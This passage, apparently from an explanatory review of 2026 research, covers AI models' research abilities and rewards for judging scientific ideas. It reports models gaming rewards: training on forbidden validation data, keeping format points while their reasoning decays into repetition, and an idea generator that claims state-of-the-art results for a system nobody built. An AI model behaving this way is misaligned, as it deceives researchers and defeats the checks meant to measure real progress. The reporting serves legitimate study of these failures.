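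compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach it

If the expert and the model finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. For example, if the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so this figure covers the other seven. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing time, compared with $9,123 for the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

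The experts were still better at checking whether a result was real. The strongest first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it risked building on improvements that were due to luck.

#### When the goal is less clear

Most research doesn't come with a reliable measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore repeated four of the tasks without telling the models how solutions would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had attempted only the original version, so the lower figures don't show how people would have done without the scoring information. But the drops suggest that part of the models'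 success came from having a clear target.

The researchers also had Claude Fable 5.0 check whether the solutions contained new methods. It searched the literature and classified 540 of the models' solutions as tuning a known method, combining known methods, modifying one or inventing one. It found no inventions among these or about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. However, the experts' solutions contained none either, so the tasks may not call for invention. The classifications also depend on a language model's judgement of novelty.

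Measured results are harder to fake than opinions, but a model can still cheat. An AI auditor looked for violations, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand. The most common was training on the data meant for checking progress, which every task forbids. The auditor flagged none of the final solutions from the four leading models it covered. If developers used the score as a training reward, they would need to keep checking, because any trick the auditor missed would be rewarded as much as a real improvement.

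Jaffe and Sherburn don't claim to measure how well a model chooses problems. A high multiplier shows that a model is good at answering a question that somebody else thought worth 40 hours. Similarly, an AI system that proves a famous conjecture shows strength in answering a question that mathematicians had already posed and judged important. Finding out whether the system would have thought to ask that question requires a separate test.

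### A reward based on experts' ratings

Training requires a score for each question, and experts can't rate thousands of them. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a reward model to predict experts' ratings of reviewers' questions about research papers. These questions are narrower than ones that open a new inquiry, but a good one can expose a flaw or suggest the next experiment.

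Experts rated 572 pairs of a question and a paper, giving 0 or 1 on each of three criteria:

- **Effort:** answering takes real thought, not just a quotation from the paper.
- **Evidence:** the question cites particular results, assumptions or arguments.
- **Grounding:** it concerns this paper's content and wouldn't fit almost any paper.

The reward model predicted these ratings correctly 72% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-5. Sharma and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Experts then rated questions about more than 100 papers, without knowing who had written them:

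| Who wrote the question | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| IntelliAsk (trained) | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The experts scored IntelliAsk slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less than half as high as the human reviewers. They didn't rate the model that IntelliAsk was trained from. On the reward model's scores, training raised the total from 0.28 to 0.55, but this is weaker evidence because IntelliAsk was trained to raise those scores.

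A smaller model trained only to imitate reviewers' questions picked up their tone, but its score from the reward model rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. Reinforcement learning brought a model of the same size to 0.17. As with clarifying questions, models learned something from a reward that they hadn't learned from imitation.

The three criteria leave out whether the answer would matter. A model could cite two results from different sections and ask how they relate. The question would look effortful, specific and grounded even if no answer would change anyone's opinion of the paper. The model could also exploit the reward model's mistakes, since the reward model gets more than a quarter of its predictions wrong.

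### Forecasting which idea will work

If a model could forecast whether an idea is likely to succeed before anyone runs the experiment, a reward could be based on that forecast. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the lowest error that random variation allows.

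In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas will better achieve a research goal, such as detecting attacks in network traffic with few false alarms. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of published methods. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%.

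In reinforcement learning, a correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could gain up to 1 more point for using the right format, with markers around its reasoning and its answer. The table shows accuracy on language benchmarks, which the training covered, and on benchmarks from other fields:

| Model | Language benchmarks | Other fields | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
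| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% | – |
| Trained on the right answers | 77.1% | 45.7% | None |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | Missing or repetitive |
| Imitated reasoning first, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | Coherent |
| Imitated reasoning first, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | Short and superficial |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. With reinforcement learning alone, the model stopped writing reasoning partway through training but still received the format points. The researchers added a penalty for replies under 600 characters, and the model then repeated three or four sentences before its answer. With Dr. GRPO, the model often wrote only that one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

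All three versions had nearly the same accuracy on language benchmarks, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. The rewards depended on the prediction and the format, but not on whether the reasoning made sense. InfoPO's reward for clarifying questions had a similar weakness, which let generic openers earn reward.

The trained models' advantage over GPT-5 mostly disappeared in other fields. However, the version trained with Dr. GRPO scored 67.5% on pairs another team had collected, compared with 51.4% for that team's system based on GPT-4.1.

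Public rankings also contain few failures, because people seldom publish methods that didn't work. The models therefore learned to rank published methods, whereas a person choosing a research question must also recognise ideas that will fail completely. Mule and colleagues haven't yet used their forecasts to train a model that proposes ideas. Such a model could earn the reward by adding a reliable component to a known method and gaining half a point on an existing benchmark. It couldn't earn the reward for a question that needed a new benchmark, because there would be no ranking to forecast.

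### Rewarding predicted citations

Citations are a broader measure of success because they show how much later work used a paper. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained a judge to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. The most accurate version of the judge chose correctly regardless of which paper was shown first in 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. Training also improved predictions when both papers came from the same researcher's work, so the judge had learned more than which topics and abstracts go with famous names.

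A smaller version of the judge then supplied the reward for a model that proposes follow-up ideas. The model writes several ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every pair:

reward for an idea = comparisons it wins ÷ comparisons it takes part in

The average reward in a group is always one-half, even if every idea in it is poor. The model can therefore learn from the reward which of its ideas the judge prefers, but not whether any of them is worth investigating.

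Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the same model before training in 81.5% of cases. But another copy, trained with a judge that had never learned from citations, won 73.0% of its comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a language model's preferences, and the citations added 8.5 percentage points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas. RQ-Bench gives another reason for caution, because its experts disagreed with LLM judges about which questions were good.

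Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, score each idea separately. They sorted papers into five categories by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. They trained a reward model to predict a paper's category from its goal and idea, then used the model to score new ideas from 0 to 5. The model predicted the exact category 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.

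Each paper in the data supplied one goal and one idea, so the reward model could get many predictions right from the goal's popularity alone. But during training it has to compare several ideas for the same goal, and its accuracy at predicting citations doesn't show how well it does that.

To test the trained model, the researchers asked LLM judges whether each of its ideas was impactful compared with the idea in a real paper on the same goal:

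| LLM judge | Untrained model | After imitating papers' ideas | After training on predicted citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |

All three judges preferred the model trained on predicted citations, but their ratings of its ideas varied widely. GPT-4.1 rated four in five of them as impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only one in five that way.

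One example that Kale and colleagues present as a success shows how a model could exploit this reward. The goal was to detect when someone holds a photo or mask up to a face-recognition camera. The trained model proposed a detailed system and wrote that it achieves state-of-the-art performance on two datasets with far fewer labelled examples, although nobody had built or tested it. The untrained model's proposal for the same goal made no such claim. This is only one example, but highly cited papers often report strong results, so a model may learn to make similar claims without having any results.

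Even accurate predictions of citations could reward the wrong thing. Kale and colleagues warn that citations reflect popularity, institutional advantage and the dominant approaches in a field, so a model could score well by proposing topics that are already fashionable. If many researchers followed its advice, those topics would attract more papers and citations, which would make the predictions seem even more accurate.
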